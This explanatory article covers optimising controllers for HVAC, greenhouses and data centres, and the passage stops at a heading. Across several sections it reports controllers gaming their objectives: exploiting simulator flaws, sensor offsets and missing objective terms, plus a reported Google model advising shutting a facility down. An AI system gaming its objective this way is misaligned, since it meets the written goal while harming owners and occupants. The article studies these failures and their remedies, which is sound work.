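# Unexpected actions by optimizing controllers in buildings, greenhouses and industrial plants

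## How buildings, greenhouses and plants are controlled

Large buildings, commercial greenhouses and factories use machines for heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting and pumping. Control systems set when each machine runs and how hard, in most cases by following fixed rules that an engineer wrote in advance. Over the past two decades, researchers and, more recently, some companies have instead given a computer program a goal, such as using less electricity, and a list of limits, and let the program work out the commands. Such a program controls many machines at once, and it occasionally does something that the people who built or run the system did not foresee. Some of these actions save energy. Others meet the goal as written but defeat its purpose, or result from a faulty sensor or model.

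Much of the research is on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, report that HVAC produces about 15 percent of global greenhouse-gas emissions and costs around a trillion dollars a year in energy. They also found that only 4 percent of 2,892 papers on model predictive control and reinforcement learning, the two main optimising methods for HVAC, reported tests in real buildings, and that industry has been slow to adopt either method.

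### A chiller plant and its layers of control

Many large buildings use a water-cooled chiller plant, which moves heat outdoors through two loops of water. In the chilled-water loop, pumps send cold water to coils inside the building. Fans blow warm air across the coils, and the water returns warmer. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine with a motor-driven compressor, moves the heat from that water into the condenser-water loop. This second loop runs to a cooling tower outside, where a fan draws air past the water and evaporation carries the heat away. Evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and is lower when the air is drier. On cold days, some plants leave the compressor off and use outdoor air to cool the water. Engineers call this free cooling, though the pumps and fans still use power.

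The simplest layer of control is the local loop. It reads a sensor, compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value) and adjusts one piece of equipment to reduce the difference, called the error. In a cooling tower, the loop speeds up the fan when the water leaving the tower is too warm and slows it when the water is too cold. Most such loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe PID as the most widely used method at this level because it is simple, robust and cheap.

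The supervisory controller sits one layer above the local loops. It chooses their setpoints and switches equipment on or off. It usually runs on, or sends its commands through, the building management system (BMS), the computers and software that read a building's sensors and command its equipment. According to *AI-Optimized Building Controls*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), 60 percent of US commercial buildings larger than about 4,600 square metres have a BMS, compared with 13 percent of smaller ones.

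Supervisory control by fixed, hand-written rules is called rule-based control, and in a cooling plant the set of rules is called the sequence of operations. Huang, Zuo and Sohn (2017), in *Improved Cooling Tower Control of Legacy Chiller Plants*, describe a typical case from a campus in Washington, D.C., with three chillers and three towers. The rules start a second chiller when the cooling load rises above about 95 percent of one chiller's capacity and stop it when the load falls below about 85 percent. A 15-minute waiting period keeps the chillers from starting and stopping too often. The tower fans hold the condenser water at 29.4 °C regardless of the weather. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, publishes a better set of rules as Guideline 36, which NIST treats as the proper baseline for testing newer control methods.

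An optimizing controller normally takes over only the supervisory layer. It sends setpoints, and the local loops carry them out as before. Interlocks, which block or stop equipment when a condition is met, still apply whatever the controller commands. The controller can still have many decisions to make. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane in which the controller issued twelve commands every five minutes. These covered the water temperature at each of three chillers and at the towers, the flow and pressure of the water, the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use, and the settings for free cooling. With just four candidate values for each continuous command, there were about ten million possible combinations.

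A greenhouse has the same control layers as a building but different equipment. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes experimental compartments with two kinds of lamp, an energy-saving screen and a blackout screen, heating pipes on the floor and at crop height, roof vents, a fogging system, a carbon dioxide supply and drip irrigation. Growers ordinarily choose the setpoints by experience, but in this experiment outside teams wrote algorithms that chose them, including the minimum pipe temperature and the minutes between waterings. A process computer, the greenhouse counterpart of a BMS, then operated the equipment according to those setpoints. Almost every device in the compartments affects more than one thing the crop needs. Lamps give off heat as well as light, and an open vent lets out moisture, warmth and carbon dioxide.

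### The problem that optimising controllers solve

Two methods dominate, model-predictive control (MPC) and reinforcement learning (RL). Both address a problem of this form:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_T}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_{\min}\le a_t\le a_{\max},\qquad g(s_{t+1},\dots,s_{t+H})\le u$$

Here $s_t$ denotes the sensor readings at step $t$, $a_t$ the commands, and $c$ the cost of that step, for example the electricity used in five minutes. The controller must minimise the objective, which is the sum of these costs over the horizon $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value, because nobody knows exactly what the weather will be or how many people will be in the building.

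*Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (Dierking, Khabbazi and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost for a single zone as a price multiplied by the heat or cooling delivered. If the designer replaces the price in dollars with kilograms of pollutant per kilowatt-hour, the same program minimises emissions instead of bills. This makes the objective easy to change, but also easy to enter incorrectly.

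The two inequalities differ in how reliably the controller can obey them, which matters for safety. An action constraint limits what the controller may command, for instance that a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 5.6 °C. Software can check this before the command goes out, so the controller can always obey it. An observation constraint limits what the sensors may later read, for instance that the supply water must stay at or below 7.2 °C for the next 15 minutes. The controller can obey that limit only by predicting correctly. Luo and colleagues had to satisfy 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints in their work with Trane. They guaranteed the action constraints but accepted small violations of the observation constraints, since weather and load made a guarantee impossible.

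MPC makes its predictions with an explicit model of the building. It plans a series of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out the first one, takes new measurements and plans again. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran it in an occupied house in Indiana. Their model treats the house like a small electrical circuit in which temperature takes the place of voltage. One resistance separates the indoor air from the outdoors, another separates it from the heavy parts of the building, and a capacitance represents the heat that the house stores. They fitted these values to past measurements and trained a separate statistical model to forecast the heat from sunshine, occupants and appliances. Every hour the program planned the next 24 hours and sent one setpoint to the thermostat. Frequent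 replanning corrects for a passing cloud but does much less to correct for a wrong resistance in the model, because every new plan uses the same wrong value.

RL learns, from data or trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward in a cooling plant is usually the energy use with a minus sign. Many RL methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and correct the estimate after each step. A common rule for doing so, Q-learning, is

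$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\left[r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a newer one. The newer estimate is the reward $r_{t+1}$ plus the highest estimated value available from the new state, weighted by $\gamma$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate toward the newer one, and $\gamma$, a number below one, makes distant rewards count for less.

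The experience can come from a simulator, from the records of an earlier controller or from the live plant. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator, so they used records and live operation. They trained ten neural networks to predict, for the following 15 minutes, the plant's average power and the highest or lowest reading of each constrained sensor. At every step the controller scored up to 100,000 permitted combinations of commands and discarded those predicted to violate a constraint. It added a penalty to the predicted energy use where the ten networks disagreed, then usually sent the combination with the lowest total. About one time in twenty, it instead tried a promising combination with a less certain outcome, in order to learn.

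The records were poor training data because the rule-based controller had hardly varied some of its settings. Networks trained on them often predicted energy use from the weather and load alone, without using the controller's commands. Their average error was still low, and the team found the fault only by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as an engineer would expect.

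Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between MPC and RL "blurry", and their own experiment supports this. The RL controller in the Indiana house used the same circuit model as the MPC controller and also planned 24 hours ahead. The difference was that it kept adjusting the model and the weights in its cost function while it ran.

### Why the parts of a plant pull on one another

Suppose, for illustration, that making the condenser water a few degrees colder raises the tower fans' power use by 12 kW and lowers the chiller's by 30 kW, because a compressor works less hard when it rejects heat into colder water. Joint optimisation, which minimises the energy use of the tower and chiller together, would speed up the fans for a net saving of 18 kW. A controller that minimises only fan energy, subject to a maximum water temperature, would let the water warm up to that maximum. Speeding up the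 fans to reduce the chiller's power use is a cross-subsystem action, meaning an action in one system taken for its effect on another.

The numbers are realistic. Each tower fan in the Washington plant draws 37 kW at full speed, and fan power rises with the cube of speed, so going from 60 percent to a little over 81 percent of full speed adds 12 kW. Going from 90 to 100 percent adds another 10 kW, more than the fan uses in total at 60 percent, but cools the water little further once it is close to the wet-bulb temperature. The best setpoint therefore depends on the weather and the load. Huang and colleagues simulated a year in which MPC chose the condenser-water setpoint every hour. Compared with a fixed setpoint of 29.4 °C, MPC saved 16 percent of chiller and tower energy on a mild day in April and 2 percent on a hot day in July.

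How unexpected an optimiser's actions are depends on the rule it replaces. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control*, trained an RL controller on a simulated plant in Brisbane and compared it with a rule that keeps the condenser water 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. The controller learned nearly the same behaviour. An exhaustive search of the options in each hour improved on the rule by only 1.3 percent, about the size of the modelling error.

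### Unexpected to whom

Tower fans speeding up on a cool evening would surprise an operator used to a fixed 29.4 °C setpoint, but not an engineer who knows the wet-bulb rule. Whether an action is "unexpected" therefore depends on whether the person judging it is the designer who wrote the objective and constraints, the operator who watches the plant through the BMS, or the occupant of the room.

Zhao and colleagues tested an RL controller in a simulated office where electricity was cheap from 11:00 to 16:00 and the price was six times higher from then until 21:00. The controller cooled the building's structure at midday and let the rooms warm up during the expensive hours, although nobody had instructed it to do so. An occupant who felt cold at 14:00 might well wonder why. But the researchers had written a rule with the same strategy as a comparison, and it cut costs by 12.0 percent, while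 the controller cut them by 5.6 percent.

One of the three kinds of unexpected action is a discovery, which the owner welcomes once somebody has explained it. For example, in the trials with Trane, the controller often set the condenser water temperature below the fixed setpoint in the sequence of operations, and total plant power tended to be lower when it did.

A loophole is an action that meets the written goal but not the intended one. Suppose that, in the tower-and-chiller example, the designer forgets to include the fans' electricity use in the objective. The controller then runs the fans at full speed for any saving at the chiller, however small, and the plant's electricity bill rises while the objective improves.

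An error comes from a wrong model or sensor. Zhao and colleagues found that whenever their simulated plant contained a physically impossible source of free cooling, the RL controller quickly exploited it. Although this resembles a loophole, the fault was in the simulated physics, not the goal, so rewriting the goal would not have fixed it. The researchers caught such faults by reporting, for every controller, how much of the cooling the building needed was not delivered and how warm the supply water became.

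An investigator can seldom tell which kind of unexpected action occurred from the action alone. Fans that speed up on a cool evening could be any of the three, so the investigator has to ask what the objective was, which constraint was active (which limit was restricting the controller) and which sensor or prediction the action was based on. The constraint is easy to overlook. In the plant that Luo and colleagues controlled, a chiller was not allowed to start and stop more than once in two hours. Two chillers sharing a load that one could carry may be running because of that limit rather than a choice about energy.

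Whether an unexpected action is an improvement can depend solely on whether a sensor is accurate. In the same trials, the chillers' own thermometers sometimes read about 1 °C higher than the master thermometer on the supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. The controller learned to set the chillers to 8.3 °C, above the apparent limit, because the master thermometer would then show 7.2 °C. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, which it was if the master thermometer was accurate. If the master thermometer had been reading low instead, the same setting would have sent water at 8.3 °C into the building while every constraint appeared to be satisfied.

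## Why an optimising controller does things nobody expected: theory and simulation

An optimiser can work exactly as designed and still surprise its designers. The causes lie in the problem it solves: its limits, what its objective counts, how accurate its predictions are, how far ahead it plans and which other controllers share the equipment. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect can be. Building simulations provide further evidence, because a researcher can remove a suspected cause and simulate the same weeks again.

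### Running exactly at the limit

A controller that minimises energy use within a comfort range will usually settle at one end of the range. Cooling an office to 23 °C takes more electricity than cooling it to 24 °C, so a controller with an upper limit of 24 °C will tend to hold the office there. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) worked out that in simulated commercial buildings, for a given airflow, the cheapest heat output for a room is always zero, the maximum, or the output that brings the room exactly to its lower or upper limit.

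Rule-based controllers rarely run that close to the limit, because the engineer who chose the setpoint left a margin for error. When an optimiser chooses the setpoint instead and is given only the limit, that margin disappears, and the operator may not have known it existed.

Suppose a room thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the controller holds its reading at exactly 24 °C. The true temperature is then above 24 °C about half the time. To keep the room within the limit 95 percent of the time, the controller has to aim lower by a back-off of

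$$\delta = 1.645 \times 0.5\ ^\circ\text{C} \approx 0.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed error stays below in 95 percent of cases. If the controller also relies on a forecast with an independent error of the same size, the combined standard deviation is 0.71 °C and the back-off grows to about 1.2 °C.

The optimiser will not add a back-off by itself, because a back-off uses more energy. The designer has to tighten the limit or replace it with a chance constraint, which requires the controller to respect the limit with a stated probability. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a chance constraint needs a model of how the weather and other disturbances vary. Neither remedy is enough if the thermometer always reads 1 °C low, since a back-off of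 0.8 °C would still leave the room 0.2 °C above the limit.

### What the objective leaves out

A controller can save energy in winter by letting in less outdoor air, which is expensive to heat. Suppose 20 people work in an office at 20 °C while it is 0 °C outside. Each person exhales about 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, and outdoor air contains about 420 parts per million (ppm). The steady concentration indoors depends on the flow of outdoor air as follows.

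| Outdoor air (m³/s) | Heat needed (kW) | Indoor CO₂ (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 520 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 620 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 920 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1,420 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 2,420 |

Cutting the flow from 1.0 to 0.2 m³/s saves 19 kW and leaves the air acceptable, so the owner would probably welcome it. Cutting it further to 0.05 m³/s saves less than 4 kW more and adds 1,500 ppm. If the objective counts only heat, nothing in it prevents the optimiser from making the second cut. Data-centre engineers describe an extreme case in which an early model recommended shutting down the entire facility.

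Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. They describe each state $s$ of the world by $L$ attributes, such as warmth, fresh air or money saved, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises strictly with every attribute. A state is feasible if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises strictly with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same limited resources. The designer gives the machine a proxy objective that depends on only $J<L$ of the attributes.

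If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

Whether the person ends up worse off is a separate matter, since the minimum might be tolerable. For that, the main theorem uses the condition that

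$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s)\ge u\}\ \text{is compact for every } u.$$

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study the condition that, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. They show that this condition holds if and only if fully optimising every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

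The theorem's assumptions do not always hold in a building. Some omitted attributes do not compete with the objective. Slower fans, for example, use less electricity and also make less noise. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its end, and in the ventilation example the early savings were real. Most importantly, it assumes that the omitted attribute can become very bad, which engineers can often prevent. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which controllers run simulated buildings. The simulator keeps every damper at least 10 percent open and recirculates at most 70 percent of the air, specifically so that controllers cannot save energy by shutting off the air. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an RL controller for an air handler. Its reward counts only the room's distance from 22 °C, but separate logic overrides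 any command that would take carbon dioxide above 1,000 ppm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose and analyse two remedies. In the first, the machine must keep every attribute omitted from the proxy at its starting value, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when there are many such attributes and some are unknown. In the second, a person regularly revises the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. A building operator could approximate the second remedy by limiting how far setpoints may move in a week and reviewing complaints before allowing further changes.

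### Picking the best of many predictions

Luo and colleagues' controller compared up to 100,000 combinations of commands at each step, using predictions that all contained some error. The combination with the lowest predicted cost may actually have a low cost, or its prediction may be far too low.

Suppose all 100,000 combinations would actually use 1,000 kW, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 kW. The largest underestimate among the 100,000 predictions averages about 4.4 standard deviations, or 88 kW. The controller therefore chooses a combination predicted to use about 912 kW, but the plant still draws 1,000 kW and saves nothing. An operator would see unfamiliar commands, with the controller switching to a new combination every few minutes for no benefit.

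Real errors are not independent. The same model makes all the predictions, so two nearly identical combinations get nearly identical errors. A mistake about the cooling load shifts every prediction by a similar amount and hardly changes which one is lowest. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the average size of the illusion is

$$4.4\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ it falls from 88 kW to 28 kW. But correlation can also do harm. If the training records contain no hours with very cold condenser water, the model's predictions may be too optimistic for every combination that includes it, and the controller will then keep choosing those combinations.

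As a remedy, Luo and colleagues added a penalty where the predictions of their ten networks differed. Suppose the networks predict 950 kW on average for a familiar combination, with a standard deviation of 5 kW between them, and 920 kW for an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 30 kW. Without a penalty, the controller picks the unfamiliar combination because its predicted power is lower. A penalty of two standard deviations raises the scores to 960 and 980, so the controller picks the familiar one instead. The method can reject unfamiliar combinations that really are better. It also fails where all ten networks make the same mistake, which is likely when they were trained on the same records.

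Theorists have asked whether a better model would solve the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares a true model $\mathcal{T}$ of the environment with an approximate one $\mathcal{T}'$. It calls the pair exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the models rank in opposite order:

$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi).$$

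A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the controller observes, and $J$ is the total reward expected from it. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, essentially any approximate model that differs from the true one in a way that affects rankings is exploitable. Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety. The proof does not show that an optimiser will choose one of the wrongly ranked policies, or that the loss will be large. For small losses, the paper derives a safe planning horizon within which no ranking reversal can exceed a chosen size.

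*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) goes further and treats the exploitation of even tiny simulator errors as inevitable. However, in *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards stayed close over 30 test runs on a simulated two-link pendulum, which the paper attributes to the short horizon and the replanning at each step. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) reports RL training on a learned model of a heated house. The model was less accurate for action sequences missing from its training data, but still good enough to train a useful controller. Model error seems to matter most when the controller searches a wide range of actions, plans far ahead and relies on a model trained on a narrow range of data, as the cooling plant's records were.

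### The end of the planning horizon

In a plan that covers only the next few hours, anything left over at the end has no value. For example, a tank might hold 1,000 kWh of cold, which a chiller can produce with 200 kWh of electricity. Electricity costs $0.10 per kWh at night and $0.30 from noon. The MPC controller plans six hours ahead, but the chiller needs ten hours to refill the tank.

The plan the controller makes shortly after midnight ends before noon. Within that plan, using the stored cold for the building's night-time load saves $20 of electricity, so the controller empties the tank by 6 a.m. The expensive hours begin to enter its plans only then. By noon the chiller can put back at most 600 kWh, for $12, and the missing 400 kWh costs another $24 at the afternoon price. The total is $36, compared with $20 if the controller had left the tank full overnight.

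Replanning every hour does not prevent this, because refilling takes longer than the warning that the horizon gives. The usual remedy is a terminal cost, an extra term $V$ that puts a price on the state at the end of the plan:

$$\min\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{T+1}).$$

Here $V$ could credit the controller with $0.30 for each kilowatt-hour of electricity that the remaining cold will later save. A full tank is then worth $60 at the end of the plan, more than the $20 from emptying it, so the controller keeps it full. The credit has to be about right, because at $0.40 the full tank would be worth $80 and the controller would keep the cold through the expensive afternoon, when it was meant to be used. Chen and colleagues avoided the issue by planning a single five-minute step and leaving the night setback and morning warm-up to fixed rules.

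An RL controller has no fixed planning horizon, but its discount factor $\gamma$ limits how far ahead it effectively plans. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found an accidental example in sbsim, a simulation of a real two-storey office building in Mountain View, California. The learning software used a factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, and the simulator separately applied a factor of 0.9. Their product, 0.891, cut the effective horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes. In a decision made at midnight, a cold office at 8 a.m. should have counted for 38 percent of its full weight, but it counted for almost nothing.

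Correcting the factor had little effect under the normal reward. But when Li and Zhang also doubled the weight on comfort, the controller began to preheat the building aggressively, and the daily energy cost rose by 3.6 percent. A longer horizon makes a controller pursue its objective more thoroughly, but whether that benefits the owner depends on the objective.

### Two controllers on the same equipment

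Two controllers that each work well alone can work badly together. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, give an equation for the water leaving a cooling tower:

$$T_{\text{out}} = T_{\text{in}} - (T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{wb}})\left(1-\exp\left[c_8\,P_{\text{pump}}^{\,c_9}\,P_{\text{fan}}^{\,c_{10}}\right]\right)$$

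where $T_{\text{wb}}$ is the wet-bulb temperature, $P_{\text{pump}}$ and $P_{\text{fan}}$ are the speeds of the pump and fan, and engineers fit the constants to plant data. Both speeds affect the same temperature. Suppose one controller adjusts the pump and another the fan, and each, knowing nothing of the other, corrects a fraction $g_1$ or $g_2$ of the temperature error at every step. The error then changes as

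$$e_{k+1} = (1-g_1-g_2)\,e_k.$$

With $g = 1.1$, either controller alone overshoots a little and settles, since each error is a tenth the size of the one before, so testing them separately would not reveal a problem. When both run, an error of 1 °C becomes −1.2 °C, then 1.44 °C, and the swings grow until a pump or fan reaches its limit.

Controllers can also conflict unnoticed, because each still meets its own goal. In many offices, one air handler supplies air at a single temperature to a group of rooms, and a damper at each room sets how much air it receives. Suppose the rooms are at 24 °C and together need 100 kW of cooling, the supply air is at 13 °C, and the fan draws 10 kW. To save chiller energy, one controller raises the supply air to 16 °C. The room controllers then open their dampers, because each cubic metre of air now carries away less heat. Airflow has to rise by a factor of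 11/8, and fan power rises by the cube of that factor, to 26 kW. If the chiller was drawing 20 kW, it would have to save four-fifths of that to offset the extra 16 kW of fan power, which is far more than warmer supply air can save.

One remedy is to let a single program make both decisions. Chen and colleagues' controller does this by trying each possible supply-air temperature, working out the best damper and heating settings for every room at that temperature, and comparing the totals.

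### Reward and simulator flaws in simulated buildings

The clearest demonstration comes from a simulated house in Brussels with floor heating and a 15 kW heat pump. Liebeskind and colleagues gave MPC and two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, the same objective, which was to minimise electricity use plus a weight $w$ times the number of degrees the house was outside its comfort limits. They repeated this for twelve weights between 0.02 and 2 and tested the controllers over two-week periods.

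At the lowest weights, none of the controllers heated the house. Discomfort totalled 2,390 kelvin-hours (degrees multiplied by hours) over two weeks, an average of about 7 °C outside the limits. In the units the researchers chose, a house that is one degree too cold for a whole day is penalised as much as the use of $96w$ kWh of electricity, where $w$ is the weight. At the lowest weight, that is 1.9 kWh. Keeping the house comfortable took about 29 kWh a day, or roughly 4 kWh for each of those 7 degrees. Below a weight of about 0.04, the controller is therefore penalised more for heating than for the discomfort that heating would prevent.

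The MPC controller started heating at a weight somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11, higher than the RL controllers needed. It planned 24 hours ahead with no terminal cost, so it did not count heat that the floor would release after that. With the same building, weather and algorithm as in the unheated house, but at a weight of 2, SAC used 16 percent less energy than the conventional controller and left 13 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with the conventional controller's 59.

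Liebeskind and colleagues deliberately chose the low weights to map their effect. In practice, designers often set the weight by trial and error. The same paper cites a review of 79 RL studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

Two further RL controllers were meant to allow no discomfort, so they automatically raised the weight on discomfort for as long as any remained. Some periods began with the house already outside its comfort limits, so discomfort never reached zero, and the weight rose to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. These controllers used 30 to 33 percent more energy than the same algorithms with a weight of 2, and still broke the limits at times.

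Chen and colleagues show that a comfort weight that works in one set of buildings can fail in another. They used the simulator from the Smart Buildings Challenge, whose score combines comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. On the 30 training scenarios, an MPC controller with a comfort weight of 3,000 scored 7.5 percent worse than one that treated the comfort limits as hard constraints. On 48 new buildings, the same weight made the score 379 percent worse, because the controller stopped maintaining comfort in almost every building. With a weight of 1,000, the controller stopped maintaining comfort even on the training scenarios, where energy and carbon costs fell by 44 percent but the overall score was about 17 times worse.

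An optimising controller gains by breaking a comfort limit when the penalty weight on violations is below the limit's shadow price, which is the saving the controller could make if the limit were relaxed by one unit. Shadow prices differ between buildings and climates, so a designer who tunes the weight on a few buildings cannot know that it is high enough for the next one.

A controller can also leave rooms uncomfortable because it has learned poorly, even when its goal is adequate. The contest's comfort weight is about four times the shadow price that Chen and colleagues estimated, so a controller cannot improve its score by abandoning comfort. An RL controller trained on that score still failed to keep the rooms comfortable after three million steps. The researchers suspect that a single reward shared by all the rooms gave it too little information about which room was causing the problem.

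The shape of the comfort penalty matters as well as its weight. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a hotel's cooling valves on a simulator built from the hotel's records. Their penalty reached its maximum when a room was 2 °C from its target. In one training run, the rooms were further off than that in 11 to 51 percent of steps, where another degree didn't increase the penalty and the learning algorithm got no signal to improve. The comfort penalty in Goldfeder and colleagues' contest has no maximum, and it grows faster once a room is more than 5 °C outside its range. Ali and colleagues also chose not to reward unusually low energy use, because a controller could earn that reward by closing a valve and leaving the room uncomfortable.

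The hotel simulator also had a fault. It made predictions by looking up similar moments in the records, where valves were open when rooms were hot. On some units, its predictions therefore linked open valves with hot rooms instead of with cooling. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened. A controller trained on those units could have learned to save energy by opening valves, the same kind of error as the impossible free cooling in Zhao and colleagues' simulated plant. The team found the fault by testing the simulator directly. A correction that forced energy use to rise with valve opening cut the error in six-hour energy predictions to about a sixth. The team later dropped the simulator and trained on the recorded data alone.

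### From simulated to real buildings

Simulation can establish causes that tests in an occupied building rarely can, because it can repeat the same day exactly. On a simulated July day, Li and Zhang's RL controller cost $37.18 to run. Holding both of its setpoints at their minimum values reduced the cost to $35.51 and broke no comfort limit. They suspected the training data, which began with records from an old schedule that ran the heating water up to 40 °C hotter than necessary. Retraining the controller without those records cut the cost to $35.57, so the records accounted for 96 percent of the gap.

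The same experiment also shows how narrow a simulated result can be. The weather was mild enough for the building to stay comfortable with almost no heating, and the comfort score ignored temperatures when the rooms were empty. A controller that had learned only to choose the lowest settings would therefore have looked excellent. Li and Zhang expect the best settings to be quite different in a cold climate, where the boiler has to run.

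Simulation also cannot show how often controllers exploit such flaws in the field. The share of weights that left the house unheated in Liebeskind and colleagues' study depends on the range they chose to test, not on the weights that engineers install. Simulated savings depend on what the controller is compared with, as well as on the simulator. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues averaged an RL controller's actions over a week and applied the result as a constant setting. This constant setting still beat the building's existing schedule, which suggests that a good part of the RL controller's advantage came from the schedule being poor.

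*Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) reports that winning contest entries cut simulated energy costs by 36 to 76 percent, and that it was hard to design a fair contest that favours solutions which transfer to real buildings. Goldfeder and colleagues plan to test winning controllers from their contest in real buildings after it closes in January 2027.

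## What data-centre operators have reported

The computer servers that fill a data centre turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove day and night. Several well-known stories of controllers surprising their operators come from data centres. Google staff told most of them, and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS told one. The people who tell these stories built the controllers, ran the sites or now sell similar products.

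### Google's first model

Google began with a model that made predictions and sent no commands. Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on the data-centre team, built it as a side project, and his manager announced it: Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, called it 99.6 percent accurate. It predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's usual measure of efficiency:

$$\text{PUE}=\frac{\text{energy used by the whole building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}$$

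Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.12 in 2013, meaning that for every 100 kWh of computing, another 12 kWh went to cooling, electrical losses and other overhead.

*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, a white paper by Gao, describes a neural network that predicted PUE from 19 inputs, including the server load, the weather and the number of cooling towers and chillers running. The network learned from about two years of records taken every five minutes. Its predictions were off by 0.004 on average, which is 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1. But PUE cannot fall below 1, so the error is 4 percent of the 0.1 above that minimum. Gao also shuffled the records before setting some aside for testing, so for most test records, the training data included a nearly identical record taken five minutes earlier or later. The low test error is therefore weak evidence that the network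 can predict PUE accurately at settings the plant has never used.

The field checks are more convincing. The model predicted that raising the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers by 1.7 °C would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google ran a site that way for three weeks, compared the results with those from earlier periods of similar load and weather, and found that PUE fell by about that much whenever the towers were cooling without the chillers.

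By about 2015, operators at five sites were using the model's advice. Kava told The Next Platform that PUE had improved by 15 percent on average. The figure cannot apply to PUE itself, because a 15 percent cut from 1.12 would give 0.95, meaning the building used less energy than the computers inside it. If he meant the energy used on top of computing, PUE fell from 1.12 to about 1.10. Kava also said that Google seldom released such know-how because it was "a competitive advantage".

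### The advice to shut down the facility

In August 2018, the trade news site CIO Dive reported second-hand that Google's early algorithms had recommended that engineers "shut down the entire facility" to save energy. The article did not attribute the quotation to a named person. Neither Gao's white paper nor Google's announcements of 2014, 2016 and 2018 mention the episode.

The story also fits poorly with PUE as the objective. Suppose a site uses 10 MW for computing and 1.2 MW for everything else, giving a PUE of 1.12. If computing drops to 1 MW and the rest to 0.4 MW, total consumption falls by almost 90%, but PUE rises to 1.4. In Gao's model, too, PUE was worst when server load was low. With everything off, PUE is undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

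The advice would make sense if the objective at the time was to minimize total energy use. It would also make sense if "facility" meant the cooling plant, because without cooling PUE approaches 1 until the servers overheat. In both cases the recommendation exploits a loophole, because the written goal omitted something the owner needed, either the servers' work or a safe temperature.

A controller could improve PUE by letting the server hall warm up, even as the building's total energy consumption rises. Servers contain small fans that speed up in warm air, and the electricity they use counts as computing energy. No such case appears in Google's accounts, though Gao notes that PUE is a ratio and does not indicate total energy use.

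### From recommendations to direct control

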